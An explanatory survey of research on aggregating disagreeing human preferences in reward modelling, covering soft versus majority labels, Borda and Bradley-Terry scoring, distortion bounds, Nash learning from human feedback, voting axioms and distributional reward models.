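### Whether keeping every vote makes reward models less decisive

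Vote shares give the right targets for pairs in the training data, but a reward model also has to score new pairs that have no votes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models favour one answer less strongly when people disagree. For both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label, all from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They measured how strongly each reward model favoured one answer over the other on 500 new examples from the dataset it was trained on.

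The reward models favoured one answer nearly as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, a regression model trained on majority labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when no rater had opposed the majority's choice, compared with 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Bradley-Terry models also favoured one answer about as strongly on both kinds of pair, even when trained on every label.

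Training on every label made the models less confident, even on pairs where raters agreed. On MultiPref pairs with agreement, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the answer it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. On HelpSteer2 it fell from 75% to 72%, and the regression model's gap shrank from 1.57 to 0.68. If the models had learned to recognise contested pairs, they could have stayed confident about the others.

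A reward model should favour one answer on some contested pairs. A 3-to-1 split can count as diverging, for example, and the right probability for it is 75%. But unanimous pairs should then get clearly larger score gaps, and they don't. Pairs that most raters called a tie are a better test, because the right probability should be close to 50%. On these pairs, the public reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs with an agreed winner. Random errors would push the figure for ties above 50%, because it is always measured for the higher-scoring answer, but 76% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2.

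One possible reason is that contested pairs often differ in length and format, and reward models may learn a strong average preference about both. Changing the labels wasn't enough in this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues then built reward models that predict a spread of scores.

### A comparison of five strategies

To see how the choice of label affects the language model itself, Ali and colleagues combined their toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models separately on each resulting dataset. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the original models.

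| Strategy | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | About 1,760 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | About 1,760 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | About 1,760 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 ≈ 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority views.

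But the strategies also differed in how much data they provided. The paper doesn't give the exact size of each training set, so the counts in the table are derived from its description of the ratings. It reports 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers, with raters unanimous on about 15% of the answers. Keeping every rating therefore provided about three times as many labels as majority voting, and about twenty times as many as the unanimous set. The shortage of data alone might explain why unanimous ratings did so badly. A separate experiment on demographic groups did use the same number of ratings for each group.

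Majority voting may have done worse because it works badly when about three people use a five-point scale. If their ratings are 1, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common, so one is picked at random. The same happens whenever an answer has only two raters and they disagree. Majority voting then works much like choosing one rater's judgment, and the two strategies had similar results. This explanation is likelier than the amount of data or the preservation of disagreement. Neither can fully explain the results, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it provided no more labels than majority voting and doesn't preserve disagreement. When three raters must choose between two answers, there is always a majority, so the 53% advantage may not apply to ordinary preference data.

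A model can also become less toxic without representing the raters better. The experiment used a single AI judge to measure toxicity, while the human raters often disagreed about which answers were toxic. In a check of 50 answers, the AI judge agreed with two human experts 85% of the time. A model that politely refused every request would score well on toxicity even if most raters disliked its answers. To test representation, the researchers would have needed to compare the models' answers with what the raters wanted, including raters in the minority.

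### Losing answers that people still accept

A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers, but not whether the other one is also good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether AI answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. The prompts covered locally sensitive subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people judged three answers and could accept as many as they liked.

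The researchers use the question of when Malaysia became independent to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. People can reasonably defend either date, but a single winning label keeps only one.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of at least two of the three raters. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards valid viewpoints that have majority support.

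The count alone doesn't show this, because raters accepted the answer in 625 of 963 judgments (65%). If each judgment were independent and random with a 65% chance of acceptance, each answer would have a 72% chance of majority support. About 80% of prompts would then have majority support for at least two of their three answers, which is almost exactly what the study found. Under a stricter standard, requiring all three raters to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had at least two accepted answers. Random acceptance would give about 18%, and with only 107 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

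The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints. For example, raters accepted one answer about a village proverb because it interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. But the paper gives only a few such examples, so they can't show how common distinct viewpoints were.

The study is better evidence of what forced choices leave out. In 70% of cases, a person judging a prompt accepted more than one of its three answers. If that person had to pick a winner, the dataset would record a loss for an answer they considered acceptable. On 44 of the 107 prompts, no single answer had the most support, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. This probably explains why answer A won on 57 prompts and answer B on only 36, even though B received slightly more acceptances (220 compared with 212). If developers also asked whether each answer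 was acceptable, they could distinguish a bad answer from a good one that came second.

### When a single consensus label is better

Vote shares are poor labels when raters disagree about a fact. Suppose five raters judge which of two answers solves an equation, and each is independently right 75% of the time. If they split 3 to 2, and either answer was equally likely to be correct beforehand, the majority has a 75% chance of being right, but the vote share would be 60%. If all five agree, the chance is 99.6%. Checking the solution would show which answer is correct, and a single label could then record it.

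*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that hard labels worked better than soft labels in mathematics, although the judgments came from a language model, not human raters. The researchers estimated whether each step of a solution was correct by having a model complete the solution eight times from that point. Soft and hard labels performed similarly at first, but hard labels did much better after the researchers filtered the data for consensus. The researchers argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 100% on a correct step adds noise.

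A much larger project also supports the case for consensus. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models, on 26 million preference pairs selected from a collection of 40 million. People checked a small part of the data, and language models judged more of it, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels. In the large automatic stage, they kept an existing label if it matched both this model's prediction and the judgment of either the language models or their best current reward model.

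In tests on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas adding curated pairs steadily improved results. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and putting them back helped further. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, adding these relabelled pairs raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The score on PPE Preference, which uses real human choices, rose from 77.3% to 79.8%.

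The improvement from reversing the discarded pairs' labels suggests that many of those labels were wrong, or at least contradicted what most people would choose. Reversing them should not have helped if opinion had been evenly divided. But this is weak evidence that human dissent is usually error. Liu and colleagues used all the pairs with original human labels in the smaller first stage, so the large automatic stage mostly corrected labels from other sources, such as AI judges. The benchmarks test whether a model picks the designated winner, so they can't show whether it represents divided opinion.

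The test of human checking is more relevant to raters. The initial reward model had an average score of 71.0. Adding labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, but scores varied by up to 0.6 points between comparable datasets. The gain was 1.1 points when people also saw notes about the task and the qualities of a good answer, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, which required them to search for evidence on factual questions and have code run to check that it worked.

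This kind of checking won't settle disagreements about length or taste, so one dataset may need both single labels and vote shares. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues had language models tag each pair by how objective and how controversial the judgment was. A developer could use similar tags to pick out factual pairs, have them checked and give each a single label, while keeping vote shares for pairs that depend on preference.

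## What a single Bradley-Terry score rewards when raters differ

Keeping every vote preserves how raters split on each pair. But a reward model gives each answer only one score, and when raters want different things, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the splits. The fitted scores then only approximate the splits, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which answers get the higher scores.

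### The Borda theorem

An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. An answer that gets 60% of the votes against one rival and 80% against the other has a Borda count of 0.7. The theorem is that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda counts if the developer has unlimited votes, compares every pair equally often and places no restrictions on the scores.

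The proof depends on what happens when the loss is as small as possible. Raising an answer's score slightly would reduce the loss if the answer had won more votes than the model predicts, and lowering it would help if the answer had won fewer. At the minimum, neither change helps, so for every answer

sum of predicted win rates against its rivals = sum of observed win rates against its rivals

An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against each rival, so its predicted sum is higher. Its observed sum must then also be higher, and dividing that sum by the number of rivals gives the Borda count.

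*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to Zermelo, who assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had produced all the results. The ranking holds even when that assumption is false, as it usually is for a group of raters.

An answer's Borda count can also be calculated as the average, across raters, of the share of rival answers that each rater likes less. It depends on how many answers each rater places below this one, but not on how much worse the rater thinks they are.

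### Many slight preferences against a few strong ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Customers give feedback on whether the assistant should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The figures below are invented to show what can go wrong.

| Students | Share | Value of an answer with grant information | Value of an answer without it |
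|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.42 |

If every student votes for the answer they value more, 80% vote to leave the information out. The reward model then learns a score gap of about 1.4 in favour of leaving it out. Including it has the higher average value, though, because the higher-income students would lose only 0.1 each while the others would gain 0.9 each. A soft label doesn't help, because the model has already learned the correct vote share of 80%.

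A reward model trained on the values themselves with squared error would learn their averages, 0.52 and 0.42. That works only if people report their values honestly and use the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### A compromise can beat the majority's favourite

The pooled score always favours the answer with more votes when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. For example, 60% of raters might rank the answers A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

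| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival with 60% of the vote and is the first choice of most raters, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives another example, in which three of five people choosing a colour put blue first, but red has the highest Borda count.

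Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although B won only 40% of the votes against A. The model also predicts that B beats C 82% of the time and A beats C 78% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's predicted win rates have the same sum as its observed win rates. For example, B's predicted rates of 58% and 82% sum to 140%, as do its observed rates of 40% and 100%.

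Whether B is a good choice depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 40% value B at 1 and A at 0, while the 60% value A at 1. If the 60% value B at 0.8, B has an average value of 0.88 and A only 0.6, so B is a good compromise. If they value B at 0.1, its average drops to 0.46 and A is better. The rankings are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over answers backed by a narrower majority. Critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

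If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A comes first instead. Halpern and colleagues point out that majority labels produce a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. The developer's choice of labels therefore determines which voting rule the reward model follows.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, it changes the probability of each answer as follows:

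new probability ∝ original probability × e^(strength × score)

The strength is higher when the developer sets a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. In this example, B scores about 0.31 higher than A. If the original model gave both answers equally often and the strength is 10, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A, even though most people prefer A.

### How the other answers affect the winner

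If the developer collected no votes on C, A would win 60–40. The winner therefore depends on which other answers raters saw and how often they saw each one.

Suppose the developer picks both answers in each pair at random from the same pool. The theorem still holds if the Borda count weights each rival by how often it appears. B ranks first when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A ranks first when C makes up less. With one copy of each answer, C is a third of the pool and B wins. If the developer adds three paraphrases of A, C falls to a sixth of the pool and A wins, although no rater's opinion has changed.

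A language model asked the same question many times will often produce several versions of one answer. Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. The developer must decide how to measure similarity, and two answers with similar wording may differ in a way that matters to raters.

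### When votes reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues split each rater's utility for an answer into the average across raters and that rater's deviation from the average. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the pooled scores rank answers by average utility, except under some unusual distributions. Random misjudgments of similar size on every answer would satisfy this condition.

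The grant example violates it because the disagreement differs between the two answers. For the answer with the information, 80% of students are 0.12 below the average and 20% are 0.48 above it. For the answer without it, 80% are 0.08 above the average and 20% are 0.32 below. Such a difference is to be expected whenever an answer matters much more to one group than to everyone else.

Pooling can misrank answers even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair. But B has a Borda count of 0.65 and A only 0.6, because B beats C by a wider margin than A beats either answer. B therefore gets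 the highest pooled score, although its average value is less than half of A's.

A better training method can't always fix this, because the votes may not contain the necessary information. Suppose half of raters value B at 3 points more than A and the other half value it at 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In a second population, half value B at 1 point more and half at 3 points less, so B is worse by 1 point on average. If people vote for the answer they value more, both populations split 50–50, and no method that uses only the votes can give the right order for both.

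According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The developer can then decide how to weigh strong preferences against weak ones. The time raters take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Why raters may gain by misreporting

When a method follows the Borda count, a rater can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% who want A have a reason to make B look worse. If some of them, making up 25% of all raters, vote for C over B although they prefer B, then B beats C by only 75% to 25%. B's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.575, and A wins with 0.6.

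To do this, raters need to know that B is A's main rival and that C is too weak to win. A contractor who judges a few hundred of many thousands of pairs has little influence on the result and probably little interest in it. The danger is greater when an organised group can submit many ratings, or when raters hold authority that Coyne compares to that of a small legislature.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a defence against manipulation. Roughly, it estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters instead of pooling the votes. A rater who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. The method only approximately prevents manipulation, partly because the estimates for each rater contain errors. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026)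 examines the more drastic option of picking one rater at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, but one person decides everything. Both methods require knowing which ratings came from which person.

### How much average utility a method can lose

A wrong ranking doesn't always do much harm. In the grant example, students get an average value of 0.42 instead of 0.52, so the better answer is worth about 1.24 times as much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this kind of ratio to compare training methods. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it might deliver only half of that.

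They assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and that each person votes according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

β measures how reliably people vote for the answer they value more. At β = 5, they choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, but they choose the better answer only 62% of the time when the difference is 0.1. The analysis also assumes unlimited votes and considers one prompt at a time.

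Under these assumptions, inconsistent voting is useful because people with weak preferences split their votes more evenly. At β = 5, the higher-income students would vote against grant information only 62% of the time, while the lower-income students would vote for it 99% of the time, so the overall vote would be almost exactly even instead of 80–20. In older models of distortion, where people always vote for the answer they value more, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

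But vote shares still don't reveal everything. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, the bound is 2.5 × 1.0135, or about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who choose the worst answer over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case.

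A population with one unusual answer shows where the bound comes from. About 9% of people value this answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 91% value it at 0 and all others at 0.04. At β = 5, the strong preferences of the few balance the weak preferences of the many, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The unusual answer has an average value of 0.092 and the others 0.036, a ratio of 2.5. The votes give no clue to which answer it is, so with many answers a method will almost certainly pick a worse one. (This population also shows a limitation of the measure, since a large ratio can come from a difference of less than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

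### Learning from a game between answers

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't reduce votes to one score per answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. In a two-player game, each player then chooses how often to give each answer, and its payoff is the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer its answer to its opponent's.

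The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example where raters split 60% to 40%, the solution is to always give A, which beats both other answers.

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. These preferences form a cycle, so every answer loses to one of the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there is always a cycle when no answer beats all the others. Even when one answer does beat all the others, there can be a cycle among the rest.

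Here the equilibrium gives A half the time, C 30% of the time and B 20%. This mixture wins half the time against each of the three answers. Voting theorists call this equilibrium mixture a maximal lottery. B has the highest Borda count (0.55, compared with 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C), so RLHF would favour the answer that NLHF gives least often. For open-ended text, developers can't list every possible answer, so they approximate the equilibrium by having the language model compete against versions of itself.

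Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee in this setting. The table compares NLHF with RLHF at β = 5, first when the language model can change freely and then when it must stay close to the original model.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.5 | At most 2.5 |
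| RLHF | Above 2.5 and at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

These guarantees are for the worst-case population, and RLHF can still do better on a particular one. In the example where raters split 60% to 40%, NLHF always gives A, even when B is the better compromise. It also leaves out the grant information if all students vote for the answer they value more, because there are only two answers and 80% of students prefer the one without it. When NLHF does mix answers, it chooses between them at random, so it doesn't match answers to the people who want them.

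### Whether the worst case for RLHF is realistic

The exponential result comes from an example with three answers. Most people like C best, see a little value in A and none in B, while a tiny minority loves B. Raters nearly always compare A or B with C, and seldom compare A with B. The minority's votes give B a slightly better record against C than A has, so B gets a higher score. This does harm because the original model almost never answers C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to. Training therefore moves nearly all the probability to B, which hardly anyone wants.

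*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model gives. When the two match, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A larger mismatch increases the loss, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The result applies to a version of RLHF that limits how high or low scores can go.

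Oko and colleagues therefore answer much of the argument that RLHF does badly on average utility. Disagreement alone doesn't make it fail badly, and developers can reduce the risk by collecting votes on answers sampled from the model they are about to train, rather than reusing a public dataset of other models' answers. Doing so doesn't remove the lower bound of about 2.5, however, and an answer that is good on average may still be very bad for a minority. Methods with guarantees for each group address that second problem.

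Public leaderboards of language models can have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between answers from two anonymous models and fits a Bradley-Terry score for each model. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may not be the most useful one on average, and that the ranking depends on which models the site compares most often. This concerns them because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

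### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

Critics also test whether training methods satisfy axioms, which are basic principles of fair voting. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) focuses on two. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the scores follow that ranking.

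The example with A, B and C violates majority consistency, because majorities support the order A, B, C but the pooled scores give B, A, C. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, because if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer does at least as well against every third answer.

However, the Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can vary independently of the others. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the answers, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, similar to training only the last layer of a reward model. They proved that Bradley-Terry training can then violate both axioms, even if every rater also ranks answers by a weighted sum of those features and the developer knows everyone's complete ranking.

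A version of their example, with invented names for the features, shows how this happens. Three answers have these levels of detail and warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of raters value detail and warmth equally, and rank the answers A, B, C. The other third want as little detail as possible, and rank them C, B, A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry score gives A the same lead over B as B has over C. But A has one more unit of detail than B, while B has one more unit of both detail and warmth than C. The two leads can be equal only if warmth has zero weight in the score.

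Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. Suppose the copy of C has very slightly less detail than C, and its gain in warmth is a little larger than its loss of detail. Everyone prefers the copy, some because it is warmer and others because it is less detailed. But the reward model gives positive weight to detail and almost none to warmth, so it scores C higher. The unanimous votes barely change these weights because the answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

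Ge and colleagues propose an alternative rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote, as far as the features allow, and never reverses a unanimous preference. They present their work as a way to compare methods, not to outperform RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than Bradley-Terry training does, though it still relies on weighted sums.

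A more flexible reward model does not by itself solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimous preferences can still be lost when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks, including the transformers that underlie language models.

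Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy show that weighted-sum models preserve unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and all the differences are the same size. In the example above, the developer would need to add pairs that differ mainly in warmth and give small differences as much influence as large ones. Real datasets don't meet these conditions exactly, but developers can rescale the differences and check which directions are rare.

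It is unclear how much these violations matter in practice, because the proofs show that a reversal can happen but not how often. In the example from Ge and colleagues, the two answers are almost identical, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Large groups of raters are also seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then score one answer higher than another even though it is both less helpful and more harmful.

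The case for majority consistency is weaker. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies majority consistency when a single rater labels each pair, but this may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the only vote on a pair is always the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy found that majority consistency can fail even with their ideal data, and they question whether developers should want it. If 51% of votes favour one set of weights and 49% favour another, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the 51% completely, so a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that in many applications a developer may prefer weights between the two.

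## Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

Suppose every rater finds one answer mediocre, while half of them love another answer and half hate it. A reward model that gives each answer a single score may score the two alike. A distributional reward model predicts the spread of raters' scores for each answer, so a developer can see that the first is mediocre and the second is divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which trains such models on ordinary preference pairs to detect hidden context that nobody recorded.

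### Two ways to describe a spread

The mean-and-variance form predicts two numbers for each answer: a mean score μ, and a standard deviation σ that measures how widely scores vary around the mean. It treats each rater's score as a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The predicted vote is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, A wins only 59% of the time, although the means haven't changed. A Bradley-Terry model could express the closer vote only by moving the two scores together. As in Bradley-Terry training, the loss for each recorded choice is −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

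The categorical form starts from a list of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each one. To find the chance that A beats B, it multiplies the probabilities for every pairing of a score for A with a score for B. It then adds up the products where A's score is higher, plus half of the products where the scores are equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the result. This form can represent raters who are split between two opposing judgments. If half would give an answer 1 and half would give it 5, a bell curve with the same mean and variance peaks at 3, a score that no rater would give.

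Both forms draw the scores for A and B independently, as if one person had judged A and another had judged B. In the previous section's grant example, independent draws from the students' values give the answer with the grant information a 36% chance of winning, but only 20% of students would vote for it. To match the votes, a model has to learn spreads that differ from the true ones.

A summary figure, r², estimates how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

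r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

If everyone agreed on each answer's score, r² would be 1. In the grant example, the true values give an r² of about 0.06, because the two means (0.52 and 0.42) are close together and students differ a lot about each answer. About 94% of the variation in value therefore comes from who is judging.

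### A test on mixed labels

HH is a good dataset for testing the method because its raters answered two questions. For half of the comparisons they chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. When a developer merges the two halves, the question each rater was answering becomes hidden context.

As expected, r² was lower for the mixture than for either set of labels alone. With the mean-and-variance form, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. With the categorical form, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the mixture under the first form and the harmlessness labels under the second both gave 0.53, r² is useful only for comparing datasets fitted with the same form. HH has one rater per prompt, so the training data contained no cases of two people disagreeing about the same pair. The models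 could learn about the conflict only from contradictory labels on similar answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested whether the predicted spread could protect against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak prompt, they paired a harmful answer with a safe one and counted how often each reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score. They also measured how often the reward models agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

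| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
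| Categorical, by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the score that 99% of the predicted distribution exceeds, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a larger standard deviation of 1.5 because it is both very helpful and very harmful. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its low quantile is about −1.5, compared with about −0.2 for the refusal.

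Predicting a spread did not help by itself. When the researchers ranked answers by their mean predicted scores, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, under which the categorical model preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, about half the single-score model's rate, though its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower.

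A developer who knows which question each rater answered can do better by training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combining them explicitly. The distributional method is meant for cases where nobody has that information, such as when raters interpreted the same instructions differently. A conflict between two questions is probably easier to detect than differences of taste among people answering the same question.

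### Using the strength of each preference

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair of answers. They changed the mean-and-variance form to predict how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as which answer wins, and to account for the same person judging both answers.

The model works with the difference between a rater's two scores. This difference has a mean of μA − μB and a variance of

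σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. Fixed cut points turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means that A is slightly better, and anything higher means that A is much better. The same cut points with a minus sign apply to B.

Suppose A's score has a mean of 1 and B's has a mean of 0, both have a variance of 1, and the scores are uncorrelated. The difference between them has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The cut point at 1.5 is 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, so about 36% of raters should call A much better. The table gives the other shares and shows how they change when the spread is wider or the scores are correlated.

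| Predicted label | Variances 1, no correlation | Variances 4, no correlation | Variances 1, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 36% | 43% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 28% | 14% | 38% |
| Tie | 22% | 13% | 24% |
| B slightly better | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| B much better | 4% | 19% | 1% |

A wider spread puts fewer predicted ratings in the middle of the scale and more at both ends, as happens when raters strongly disagree. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted share of each label close to its actual share among the raters' labels.

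Zhang and colleagues estimated the correlation by multiplying the share of raters who called the pair a tie by a constant between 0 and 1. This makes sense for near-identical answers, which a rater will tend to like or dislike together. But the estimate can never be negative, so it can't represent pairs where people who like one answer tend to dislike the other. In the grant example, the students who value one answer most value the other least, so the correlation is −1, but the formula would set it to zero because nobody there would call the pair a tie.

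HelpSteer2 also has separate scores for each answer, so the researchers trained a second kind of model on it to predict the share of raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. An answer with 20% 1s and 20% 5s gets 0.04, while one with 2% 1s and 60% 5s gets 0.012.

### How well the models find contested pairs

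The researchers tested whether each model could separate diverging pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For single-score models, they treated a small score gap as the sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, they compared the gap between the means with the two standard deviations.

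| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

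The single-score models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying contested pairs, since they favoured one answer about as strongly on those pairs as on agreed ones. The version with graded labels found contested pairs more often and predicted raters' choices just as accurately. The version trained only on which answer won, using the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, detected some disagreement but was barely better than chance at choosing the preferred answer in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues changed the labels and added the correlation at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

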